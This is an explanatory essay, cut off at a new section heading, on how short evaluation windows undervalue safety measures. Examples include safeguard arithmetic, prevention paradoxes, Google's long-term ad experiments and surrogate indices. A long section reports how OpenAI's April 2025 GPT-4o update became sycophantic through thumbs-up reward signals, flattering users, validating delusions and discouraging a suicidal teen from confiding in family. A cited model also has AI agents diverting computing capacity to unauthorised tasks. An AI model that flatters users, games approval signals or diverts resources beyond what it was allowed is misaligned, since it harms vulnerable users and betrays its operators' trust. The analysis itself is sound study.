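# How short review periods undervalue safety measures whose benefits come late or are never seen

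## Why a short review period undervalues safety

Horizon bias is the error people make in valuing a safety measure when they stop counting before its benefits arrive. Safety measures are especially prone to it because they immediately take money or working time or reduce product quality, while the accidents they guard against might not have happened for years, if ever. Refinery managers face this problem when they set maintenance budgets, legislators when they vote on flood defences or preventive medicine, and AI companies when they decide how long to test a model before release.

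The evaluation window is the period whose costs and results a review counts, such as a quarter, a test period or a budget cycle. An averted failure is a harmful event that would have happened, or would have been more likely, without the safety measure. Nobody can observe an averted failure, so analysts infer it by comparing what happened with an estimate of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the measure.

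*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a legal and economic study of insurers as private regulators, quotes John Downer's explanation of why review periods are short. Downer, who has written a book on catastrophic technologies, argues that managers hold their posts for a few years at a time and that corporate strategy has to satisfy investors and quarterly earnings reports. It is therefore hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents, however bad they would be.

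### The arithmetic of a window

Suppose a firm pays a cost *C* today for a safeguard, and the protection begins at date *s*. In each period *t* from then on, the safeguard lowers the probability of a failure by Δ*p*, and a failure would cost *L*. The firm marks down future sums by a discount rate *r*, the yearly percentage that makes a later dollar comparable with one today. For a reviewer who stops counting at date *H*, the safeguard is worth

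$$V(H) = -C + \sum_{t=s}^{H} \frac{\Delta p_t \, L_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

If *H* falls before *s*, the sum is empty and the safeguard appears to have costs but no benefits. Horizon bias is the difference between *V*(*H*) and the same sum extended to the end of the safeguard's life.

If a safeguard costs $1 million now and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million failure from 4% to 2% for ten years, each year of protection is worth 2% of $100 million, or $2 million. The ten-year total is $20 million before discounting. A reviewer who counts only one quarter can credit the safeguard with at most $0.5 million, and only if the protection starts on the first day.

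| Evaluation window | Expected benefit counted | Value after the $1 million cost | Chance of no failure without the safeguard | Chance of no failure with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $0.5 million | −$0.5 million | 99% | 99.5% |
| One year | $2 million | $1 million | 96% | 98% |
| Four years | $8 million | $7 million | 85% | 92% |
| Ten years | $20 million | $19 million | 66% | 82% |

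A short review period undervalues safety measures for three reasons. It ends before most of the benefits arrive. The benefits are harms that didn't happen, which no record shows. And after one lucky period without harm, the reviewer can wrongly conclude that the measure was unnecessary.

The early cutoff is the easiest problem to fix, because anyone who knows the cost, the change in probability and the loss can extend the calculation over a longer period. In this example, the cutoff matters only in very short reviews. The expected benefit equals the cost after six months, so an annual review would already approve the purchase. Lead times make the problem worse. If the same safeguard takes eighteen months to install, an annual review would show a cost of $1 million and no benefit, even though the purchase is worth $19 million over its life. The other two problems remain even with a ten-year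 review period.

### Benefits that leave no record

The $0.5 million in the table is more credit than the safeguard would get in a firm's accounts, because it is a probability multiplied by a loss, and accountants don't record such figures. After the first quarter, the accounts show a payment of $1 million and, almost certainly, no failure. Without the safeguard, they would still show no failure 99 times in 100. Even after ten years, a firm that never bought the safeguard has a two-in-three chance of having had no failure, and could reasonably question whether its more careful competitor gained anything by buying it.

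A familiar complaint is that people get no credit for preventing problems, and Repenning and Sterman made it the title of a 2001 paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. The organisational theorist Karl Weick described safety in 1987 as a "dynamic non-event", as Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues recount in *HRO and RE* (2019), a comparison of two schools of safety research. Safety is a non-event because, in a later wording, "successful outcomes rarely call attention to themselves". It is dynamic because people keep making small corrections that hold problems in check for the moment. Safety depends on this work continuing, but a manager who cuts its budget may see no change for a while. This is how the capability trap begins, a cycle in which cutting maintenance raises output now but lowers reliability later, which creates pressure for more cuts.

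Erik Hollnagel, from the rival school, objected that nobody can count a non-event, or even notice one. He proposed treating each activity that goes well as the event and counting those instead. He points out that a failure rate of one in 10,000 leaves 9,999 successes to learn from. This is a useful way to study how people keep work on track, but it doesn't help to value the safeguard, because the number of successes is just the total minus the number of failures. Counting 995 quiet quarters in a thousand instead of 990 gives the same information as counting five failures instead of ten.

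Insurance does better, at least in principle. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues that insurers can bring future costs forward by charging higher premiums. An insurer charging only the expected loss would charge the firm $4 million a year without the safeguard and $2 million with it. The safeguard's benefit would then appear in the first quarter's accounts as a $0.5 million saving on premiums, though a one-quarter review would still leave out the remaining $19.5 million. The insurer would also take on the hard task of working out that the probabilities are 4% and 2%. Trout concedes that insurers feel short-term pressure as well: an underwriter can write more business this year and leave the claims to a successor.

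### What a quiet period teaches

A quarter without a failure is only weak evidence that the danger was small. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that, without the safeguard, the firm runs a 4% yearly risk of failure or no risk at all. After one quiet quarter without the safeguard, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, lowers the probability that the risk is real from 50% to 49.7%. Ten quiet years lower it to 40%. If the safeguard was running throughout, ten quiet years lower it only to 45%, because quiet years are then likely whether or not the risk is real.

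A reviewer who concludes from one good quarter that the danger was imaginary is treating a shift of a quarter of a percentage point as proof that there was no danger. People do reason this way, and psychologists have reproduced related mistakes in experiments with near misses, events that could have become serious failures but did not. Trout gives some reasons in a survey of research on insurance buying. People judge an event's probability by how easily they can recall an example, and they tend either to exaggerate very small probabilities or to round them down to zero. Trout reports that managers show these biases too, though older firms in industries that have already had a catastrophe tend to handle rare risks better.

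Acting on the mistake doesn't usually lead to its correction either. A firm that drops the safeguard has a 96% chance of a first year without a failure. If a failure does come, the manager who cancelled the safeguard may well have changed jobs by then.

Could a patient firm simply collect more experience? Suppose analysts want to tell a 4% yearly failure rate from a 2% rate with ordinary statistical confidence. By convention that means a 5% significance level (if the safeguard made no difference, the test would wrongly report one 5% of the time) and 80% power (if the safeguard really does halve the rate, the test detects it 80% of the time). The standard sample-size formula for comparing two proportions gives

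$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.04\times0.96+0.02\times0.98)}{(0.04-0.02)^2} \approx 1{,}140$$

Analysts would need 1,140 firm-years of data with the safeguard and as many without. An industry of ten firms, half of them protected, would take 228 years to produce that much. Dividing the data into quarters would not help, because analysts would then need about 4,670 quarters for each group, which is slightly more time. During a comparison meant to justify a $1 million purchase, about 68 failures would occur, at a cost of $6.8 billion.

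Even these figures overstate how much can be learned from experience. They are based on the assumptions that the firms are alike, that the technology doesn't change, and that firms buy the safeguard at random. In practice, careful firms buy safeguards, and they also have fewer accidents for other reasons.

The size of the problem depends heavily on how rare the failure is. If the safeguard cut a yearly failure rate from 40% to 20%, about 80 firm-years with it and 80 without it would be enough to detect the difference. Trout draws a similar distinction in AI development. Chatbots that present invented claims as fact cause frequent, small accidents and put customers off, so companies have a commercial reason to fix the fault. Preventing rare catastrophes brings no such reliable commercial advantage. Horizon bias should therefore be weakest for a product's everyday failures and strongest for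 rare disasters, where a firm's own history is nearly useless and estimates have to come from engineering models, tests or the pooled records of many firms.

### Other reasons for spending little on safety

A firm that rejects the safeguard may not be making this error. At least three other motives lead to the same decision, and a longer review period would not change any of them.

A short review period differs from a discount rate, which expresses a deliberate preference for the present. A discount rate shrinks later benefits gradually, and people can defend a high or a low one. A quarterly review gives full weight to a benefit on the last day of the quarter and none to a benefit the next morning, which hardly anyone would defend as a preference. In the example, the ten years of protection are worth $14 million at a 7% discount rate and still $3.9 million at 50%, with each year's benefit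 counted at the year's end. The rate would have to reach almost 200% a year before the safeguard stopped paying for itself, so impatience can't explain why a firm that borrows at 8% would reject it.

A society can have good reasons to be impatient. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a theoretical paper on the risk of human extinction, argues that this risk raises the rate at which a society discounts the future, so a greater danger weakens the incentive to prevent it. The paper uses this to explain underinvestment in pandemic prevention, climate policy and AI safety. Its explanation competes with horizon bias, because a society could reason this way even without a review period. The effect is largest when benefits stretch over generations. Adding two percentage points for extinction risk to a 3% discount rate would lower the value of the ten-year safeguard only from about $17 million to $15 million.

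A firm can also reject a safeguard because the losses it prevents would fall mostly on outsiders, even if the firm counts every year correctly. If strangers would bear $96 million of the $100 million loss, the firm's own share of the benefit is $80,000 a year, or $0.8 million over ten years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, treats this as a market failure. Many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to reduce them. The report's example is a system that lets people make fake intimate images of others, who bear the harm. It adds that incentives weaken when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace", which mixes the problem of delay with the problem of who bears the loss.

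*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to tasks the owners never authorised. The more capacity the agents divert across the whole economy, the more likely a loss that hits everyone. Each investor accounts for this shared risk but treats it as fixed, since one firm's choice barely changes it. In the version with a single industry, and under stated conditions, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity would leave people better off. Investors in the model invest too much even though they foresee how their agents will behave, so short reviews are not the cause of the overinvestment.

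A firm may also refuse a safeguard because it fears being overtaken. Suppose that installing the safeguard delays a product and rivals take business worth $25 million. The total cost is now $26 million against a benefit of $20 million, so refusing is the right choice for the firm, although it would lose little business if every rival accepted the same delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same pressure on developers, who risk losing customers to a less cautious rival if they postpone a release for more testing. A longer review period can even strengthen this motive to refuse, because a lost market may stay lost for years. Trout notes that investors in early 2025 valued OpenAI at $300 billion, about 75 times its last annual revenue. Investors who pay that price are looking a long way ahead. If such a company skimps on safety, racing is at least as plausible an explanation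 as short-sightedness, though Trout thinks that the race also ties firms, especially start-ups, to short-term targets.

### A claim to be tested

The evidence does not justify treating every refused safety budget as a case of horizon bias. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 review, says that economic theory predicts underinvestment when consequences come long after actions, but that empirical evidence is scarce. It adds that a company that takes the long view may instead invest in safety to protect its reputation. Trout reports a large body of sociological research in which managers resist safety spending that conflicts with profits, but adds that this does not by itself show inefficiency.

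Some safety measures are not worth their cost. If the $1 million safeguard in the example cut the yearly risk from 4% to only 3.95%, ten years of protection would be worth $0.5 million, and the safeguard would not be worth buying over any review period within its life. A one-quarter review would correctly reject it, but only by luck. More checking does not always help even when the danger is real. In Pinter's model, when all firms spend more on verifying their AI agents, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and the agents' incentive to divert capacity partly returns. A coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still raise welfare, but extra verification with capacity unchanged may not.

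The costs of caution can also arrive late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes this point against the argument that preparing too much for advanced AI is always cheaper than preparing too little. Money spent on speculative scenarios is unavailable for present problems or useful applications, and these losses are "often diffuse and delayed". In the formula, *C* would then be a stream of costs, some of them falling after *H*, and a short window would omit some of the costs as well as some of the benefits. Whether it undervalues or overvalues a safety measure overall depends on which stream is longer.

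A reviewer may also choose a long enough review period but underestimate the probability of an accident, so that a safety measure appears to have little value even over twenty years. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI systems with past industrial disasters, lists short-term financial thinking and poor risk perception as separate preconditions of disaster, both common in the technology sector. It argues that organisations often calculate a risk by multiplying together many small failure probabilities that they have merely assumed, and then ignore the tiny result.

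To establish horizon bias in a real decision, one needs to show that the measure was worth its cost over its whole life, using the decision-maker's own losses and discount rate, and that a longer review period would have reversed the decision. Historians can usually find the review period and the cost, so most of the argument will be about the value of the averted loss.

### The preparedness paradox and Rose's prevention paradox

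The preparedness paradox is the mistaken inference that a danger was never serious because preparation kept the damage small. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh pointed to the present silence about the ozone hole and acid rain to suggest that neither had been worth worrying about, when regulation had greatly reduced both. A health service that catches an outbreak early faces the same difficulty: with no mass deaths to point to, it has no plain evidence that the effort was justified. (The phrase is older than this meaning. General Omar Bradley used it before a congressional subcommittee in 1949 for a different dilemma, that a country can bankrupt itself by paying for military readiness and yet cannot do without it.)

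This is close to the lesson of the lucky quarter, but the quiet has a different cause. In the example, out of 200 quarters with the safeguard running, on average 198 would have been quiet without it, one is quiet because of it, and one has a failure despite it. When a failure is rare, nearly all of the quiet is therefore luck. The preparedness paradox proper applies to dangers that were almost certain to do harm if people had done nothing, as with the ozone layer. A safety manager who credits the safeguard with every quiet quarter also overstates its effect, because 198 of the 199 would have been quiet without it.

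Many writers call all this the "prevention paradox", but that was already the name of a different idea, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in 1981. Rose observed that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. In figures he used, mothers under 30 had the lowest individual risk of bearing a child with Down's syndrome but accounted for half of all such births, because there were so many of them; mothers of 40 and over accounted for 13%. Reducing the total therefore requires prevention that reaches many people, each of whom gains little. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* expresses this idea through the number needed to treat, which is the number of people who must take a measure for one to benefit. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* argues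 that a measure that asks many people to change their habits to prevent a few cases feels unrewarding and may have weak public support.

Rose's paradox would hold even if the benefits came tomorrow and everyone knew their exact size. A version of it applies to the safeguard, which averts one failure on average for every five firms that run it for the full ten years. Most buyers therefore get nothing for their $1 million, even though a hundred buyers together avert $2 billion of losses for $100 million.

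Rose's paradox is easily confused with the preparedness paradox. In *COVID-19*, written in July 2020 about that spring's shutdowns, Sturmberg, Tsasis and Hoemeke (2020) observed that people undervalue or resent prevention because its benefits are out of sight. They called this a modern example of Rose's paradox, but it is much closer to the preparedness paradox. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Adding up the benefits across a population addresses Rose's paradox but does little for the preparedness paradox, since a whole country can look back on a small epidemic and decide that it overreacted.

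## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and longer user tests

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. By the weekend users were complaining that the chatbot had become absurdly flattering, and on 28 April the company began to withdraw the update. AI researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree too much sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's own testers had noticed something wrong before the launch, so the safety measure it passed up was a delay to investigate their doubts. The drawback of a delay would have been immediate, since everyone would have waited longer for a version that test users preferred, while the benefit would have been preventing a failure.

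### How OpenAI approved the update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem dated 2 May, describes four kinds of check before a launch. Offline evaluations score a model on fixed sets of tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. Expert staff talk with the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations look mostly for direct harm by malicious users, but also cover high-stakes questions such as those about suicide. A small A/B test gives the model to some users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses and patterns of use. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but mostly to track progress rather than to stop launches.

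OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

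Researchers already knew that people's ratings can reward agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people would prefer. Some OpenAI staff had warned against overusing such signals, according to *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report. Early versions of GPT-4o that engineers had trained heavily on user preferences showed little improvement in science or reasoning. But users liked the model, so engineers kept relying on those preferences in later updates.

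Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the launch decision for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and said it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language.

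OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy with which to quantify this impression. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI had to weigh its testers' unease against good results elsewhere, and it launched HH because test users liked it. It later described the decision as "the wrong call". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but in July 2025 Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) still listed who had authorised the release as an open question.

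The A/B test was also less independent than it looked, because OpenAI had trained HH partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then counted those ratings among the test's measures. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved.

### Harms outside the test

OpenAI did not say in the post-mortem how long the A/B test ran. The previous update had come out in late March, so the test of HH probably lasted less than a month, which would be normal. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, puts the typical length of an experiment at three days to three months.

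A few weeks of testing can show whether people like a chatbot's replies, but may be too short to show whether some of them are becoming dependent on it, withdrawing from their families or developing delusions. Such people can even look like satisfied customers in the usage data, because they come back every day.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified almost 50 people who had a mental health crisis while they were talking with ChatGPT. Three died, and nine had to go to hospital. The chatbot told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August.

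These cases show that the crises happened, but not how often ChatGPT caused them. Among 800 million weekly users, some crises would coincide with heavy use of ChatGPT by chance, and reporters have no comparison group to estimate how many. The true number could also be much higher than 50, because reporters mostly learn of people who come forward or whose families do. HH is unlikely to explain many of the cases, because it was public for only about four days.

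A larger A/B test could have detected some of this harm. OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people. Suppose a new version raised that share by half, to 0.105%. A test would need about 112,000 users in each group to detect the change, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for the safeguard. That is a tiny fraction of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. Nobody was measuring distress, however, which was a bigger obstacle than sample size. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological crisis.

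Deaths and hospital admissions are harder to test for. If a version doubled the risk of some outcome from one in a million users to two in a million, a test would need about 23.5 million users in each group to detect the difference, and the testers would have to find out what happened to those users after they closed the app.

OpenAI did not put a value on the harm that a delay might have averted in either of its two public accounts. It could have made a rough estimate if it had measured users' distress. At a rate of 0.07%, about 350,000 of the 500 million weekly users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a version increased that number by a tenth, 35,000 more people would show these signs, and at $1,000 of harm each the loss would be $35 million. The increase and the $1,000 figure are invented, but a test could estimate the increase.

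### A missing measurement or a short window

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the episode, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

This can't be the whole explanation, because some users objected within two days. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Someone could probably have found the fault in an afternoon by giving HH a hundred bad business ideas and counting the compliments. Lambert (2025), who writes about how companies train AI models, makes much the same diagnosis in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release, but it could not measure the one that mattered, and its researchers then trusted the numbers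 over a gut feeling.

Catching HH's sycophancy might have required a better test than the standard ones, though. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that training models to win good feedback from users barely changed the models' scores on standard sycophancy tests.

It isn't clear that most users disliked HH. Test users had preferred it, and the Times attributes the complaints to the "most vocal" part of the public. Lambert suggests that HH may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. OpenAI withdrew HH before anyone could see whether users would tire of it. If they had kept coming back, a longer A/B test with the same measures would have led to the same decision, with more confidence.

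The short window matters more for slower harms, and the version that replaced HH shows this better than HH does. OpenAI went back to its late-March update, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic. Chief executive Sam Altman had complained publicly that the last couple of updates, including GG, were too flattering. But GG had improved the model's performance in mathematics, science and coding, and the company did not want to lose those gains. GPT-4o remained the default model until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

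By then OpenAI had evidence from a study that ran longer than the usual tests. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and run a month-long study of 981 people. On average, those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't establish that heavy use harmed them, since unhappy people may use a chatbot more. The findings appeared in March 2025, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, and the safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorously designed, and the idea lapsed for months before OpenAI introduced break reminders in August.

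### Return visits as a sign of usefulness

OpenAI has a reasonable case for counting return visits. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". People it really helps will also subscribe for the long term, so the company's interests match theirs.

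Return visits capture later effects than a thumbs-up does, since someone who receives bad advice on Monday and discovers it may not come back on Friday. But people also return to a chatbot that flatters them, and HH did especially well on this measure. Return visits show whether people want to use a chatbot, but not whether it helps them or makes them dependent.

Lambert rejects the idea that OpenAI deliberately made its chatbot flattering to keep people hooked. He has talked with people who train model behaviour at several laboratories and reports that they are not thinking about retention. The Times describes return visits as an important measure for OpenAI's product team. Both accounts can be true, because a company can choose a flattering model for its retention figures even if no one who trained it was trying to raise them.

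### Launch reviews after the rollback

OpenAI promised to treat invented facts, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to its testers' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle changes. Finally, it said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. Only this last promise clearly lengthens the evaluation period. Most of the others fill gaps in what OpenAI measures or change how much the results count.

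Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently. In October, outside tests by psychiatrists at Stanford and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

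Some users found the safer model cold. That same month Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. With that deadline, the company could lose visits within weeks if the chatbot was less flattering, while a count of daily users would never show the crises it averted. The memo is evidence of commercial pressure, but it doesn't show that OpenAI removed a safeguard to reach the target. Competition could have produced the same pressure even if OpenAI had judged results over a longer period. In December Altman declared a "code red" and ordered improvements to ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, according to an AP report on a Wall Street Journal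 story.

By 2026 OpenAI was using harder tests before launches. The system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document published with that model in July, reported results on conversations representative of difficult ones from real use. OpenAI had introduced these tests because its older ones had become too easy to show further progress, and it used the same kind for an update in August. They are closer to what users bring to a chatbot, but they measure what the model writes, not how the user is doing three months later. In September OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

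### Google's long-run advertising experiments

Google faced a similar problem with a simpler product, search advertising. Showing more ads beside search results raises revenue at once, but over the following months users may learn to ignore the ads. An ordinary A/B test measures the immediate gain and may end before most of this learning has happened.

Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that a longer test alone did not solve this. The change from learning was small, and seasons or other updates to the system shifted the immediate effect by more. So they added a second stage. In the first stage, which lasted several months, one group of users saw the normal number of advertisements and another saw more. In the second, both groups saw the same advertisements, so any remaining difference in how often they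 clicked had to come from what they had learned.

The drawback was that results came only at the end. To follow the learning as it happened, the researchers gave the heavier advertising to a new random set of users each day, drawn from people who had almost always seen the normal amount. On any given day they could then compare two groups looking at the same heavy advertising, one used to it and one not. (Strictly, they tracked browser cookies and not people.)

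Users' willingness to click gradually levelled off at a new rate. In *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on this work, Hohnhold and O'Brien report that the change was caused by the quality of the advertisements users had already seen or clicked. Users learned to ignore advertisements after seeing poor ones and became more willing to click after seeing good ones.

Some invented figures show how this can mislead a review. Suppose more advertisements raise revenue by 5% immediately, but users' willingness to click eventually falls by 6%, with half of the fall in the first two months. After *t* months, revenue relative to the old level is

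$$1.05 \times \left[1 - 0.06\,(1 - 2^{-t/2})\right]$$

The company is 4% ahead after two weeks and 0.9% ahead after three months, but 0.5% behind after six months and 1.3% behind in the end. Even after a three-month test, a reviewer who read only the latest result would approve the change, but one who had measured the learning separately could fit the curve and predict the eventual loss.

Google used what it learned from the experiments to change the auction that decides which advertisements appear. From 2011, the ranking took account of an advertisement's long-term effect on users. The experiments also led Google to cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. They were describing their own employer's decisions, but the company did give up immediate revenue.

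The result may not hold for other services. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) hid 82% of advertisements from people using Facebook and found that they spent only 6% more time there. The comparison with ChatGPT is also limited, because Google lost clicks when its users learned to ignore advertisements, so a longer test was enough to measure the lost revenue. A ChatGPT user who suffers a breakdown after months of flattery may keep paying for a subscription, in which case the harm would not appear as lost revenue even in a longer test.

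### How often longer tests reverse a decision

Most short tests correctly show whether a change will help or hurt in the long run. The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted agreed that a change rarely helps at first and hurts later, or the reverse. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same launch decision as two months.

That figure offers limited reassurance because most tests find no clear effect over either period. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports on Netflix tests that used early data to forecast the two-month result. The two-month results supported 79% of the launches that the forecasts supported, but the forecasts identified only 65% of the changes that the two-month results supported launching. If the two-month results support launching about one change in ten, the two methods would still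 agree 95% of the time. Two months is also a short time to look for late harm.

The exceptions are concentrated in a few areas, including content quality. Facebook removed some of its quality filters for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. YouTube ranked videos lower if it classed them as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. Flattery in a chatbot is more like these cases than like a new button, so its early effect on use could plausibly reverse later, though nobody has shown that this would have happened with HH.

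### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

A company can't wait two years before every decision, but it can try to predict the late outcome from early measurements, called surrogates. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine several surrogates. The method needs an experiment that records who received the treatment and their early measurements, and a set of older records that includes the same early measurements and the late outcome.

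Analysts first use the older records to estimate the average late outcome *Y* for people with early measurements *S* and background characteristics *X*:

$$\mu(S,X) = E[\,Y \mid S, X\,]$$

A surrogate index is a prediction of a long-term outcome from short-term results, based on older records. Researchers calculate it for everyone in the experiment and compare the averages of the treated and control groups. Suppose smaller classes raise test scores by three points in mathematics and two in reading. If, in older records, each mathematics point goes with a graduation rate one percentage point higher, and each reading point with a rate half a percentage point higher, the index predicts a rise of four percentage points.

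Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, officials randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised average quarterly employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers then set aside Riverside's late results and tried to predict them. They used records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to link early employment, earnings and welfare payments to employment over all nine years.

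| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (percentage points) | Nine-year effect predicted by the index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, a forecast that assumed the effect so far would last would have been 11.7 points, nearly twice the actual effect. The short window made the programme look too good because its early gains later faded. The index gave 6.1 points, seven and a half years before the full result was available. It accounted for the fading because it was based on older records that showed how much early employment was worth over nine years.

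The method depends on three assumptions. The treated and control groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The relation between early measurements and late outcomes must be the same in the older records as in the experiment. The early measurements must also capture all of the treatment's effect on the late outcome, a condition statisticians call surrogacy. Under this condition, if two people have the same early measurements and background, knowing which of them was treated does not help predict their late outcomes.

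With the full Riverside data, the researchers could check their assumptions. Surrogacy clearly failed with one quarter of early data, but with six quarters they found no significant sign of failure. The older records did differ significantly from Riverside's at six quarters, but by only about one percentage point, so the prediction still held. It depended heavily on the assumptions, though. Without assuming surrogacy, the six-quarter data were consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

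### Training on the surrogate

The method is more likely to fail when people try to raise the surrogate itself. Suppose managers learn that their programme will be judged on six quarters of employment, so they place everyone in temporary jobs that last eighteen months. The index would still predict a lasting gain, because people in the older records who were employed for six quarters usually had better prospects. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were more likely to buy, but clickbait can raise clicks without making anyone more interested in the product.

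Thumbs-up ratings were useful to OpenAI, as clicks were to advertisers, because they often accompanied the result it wanted, in this case a good answer. But once a company trains a model to earn these ratings, the model can also earn them by flattery. A user of the old version and a user of the new one may then give equally good ratings, though only the first has received sound advice. Surrogacy fails because predicting the quality of the advice now requires knowing which version the person used as well as the rating. Older records also mislead, since they come from models that had not learned to seek approval through flattery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general point that maximising a measure correlated with a goal does not necessarily maximise the goal.

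The error can be large enough to reverse the conclusion. People with plenty of free time use a service heavily both now and later, so old records exaggerate how much an extra visit today increases loyalty next year. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how, with hidden causes like free time, a change can raise short-term engagement while lowering long-term retention. A participant in the workshop reported by Sigerson and colleagues gave a cruder example. Engagement after seven days may have predicted engagement after 60 in the past, but it stops doing so if a team sends every user a notification on the seventh day.

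Optimising for a surrogate sometimes works. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to decide which customers a firm should target, then waited for the true 18-month revenue. After the first month of data, the index's estimate of the average effect was indistinguishable from the true one. The index probably stayed accurate because the firm was only choosing whom to target and had no new way to raise the index. Reinforcement learning gives a model much more freedom, because the model can discover kinds of response that were rare in the older data.

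Adding more surrogates helps, because a harmful model would have to score well on all of them to go unnoticed. OpenAI could compare ratings with return visits, signs of distress in conversations and surveys of users' wellbeing, and keep some of these measures out of training so that they remain independent checks. But Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, which is needed at least to check whether the surrogates still work.

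Long experiments are difficult for a chatbot company. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a six-month test of one version would probably outlast that version. A company could instead test the style across updates by keeping a random group of users on a less flattering one and comparing their retention and wellbeing with everyone else's, much as Facebook kept a group of users without some of its quality filters for two years. However, some users in the group would prefer the flattery and might leave.

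## Refinery maintenance at DuPont and BP

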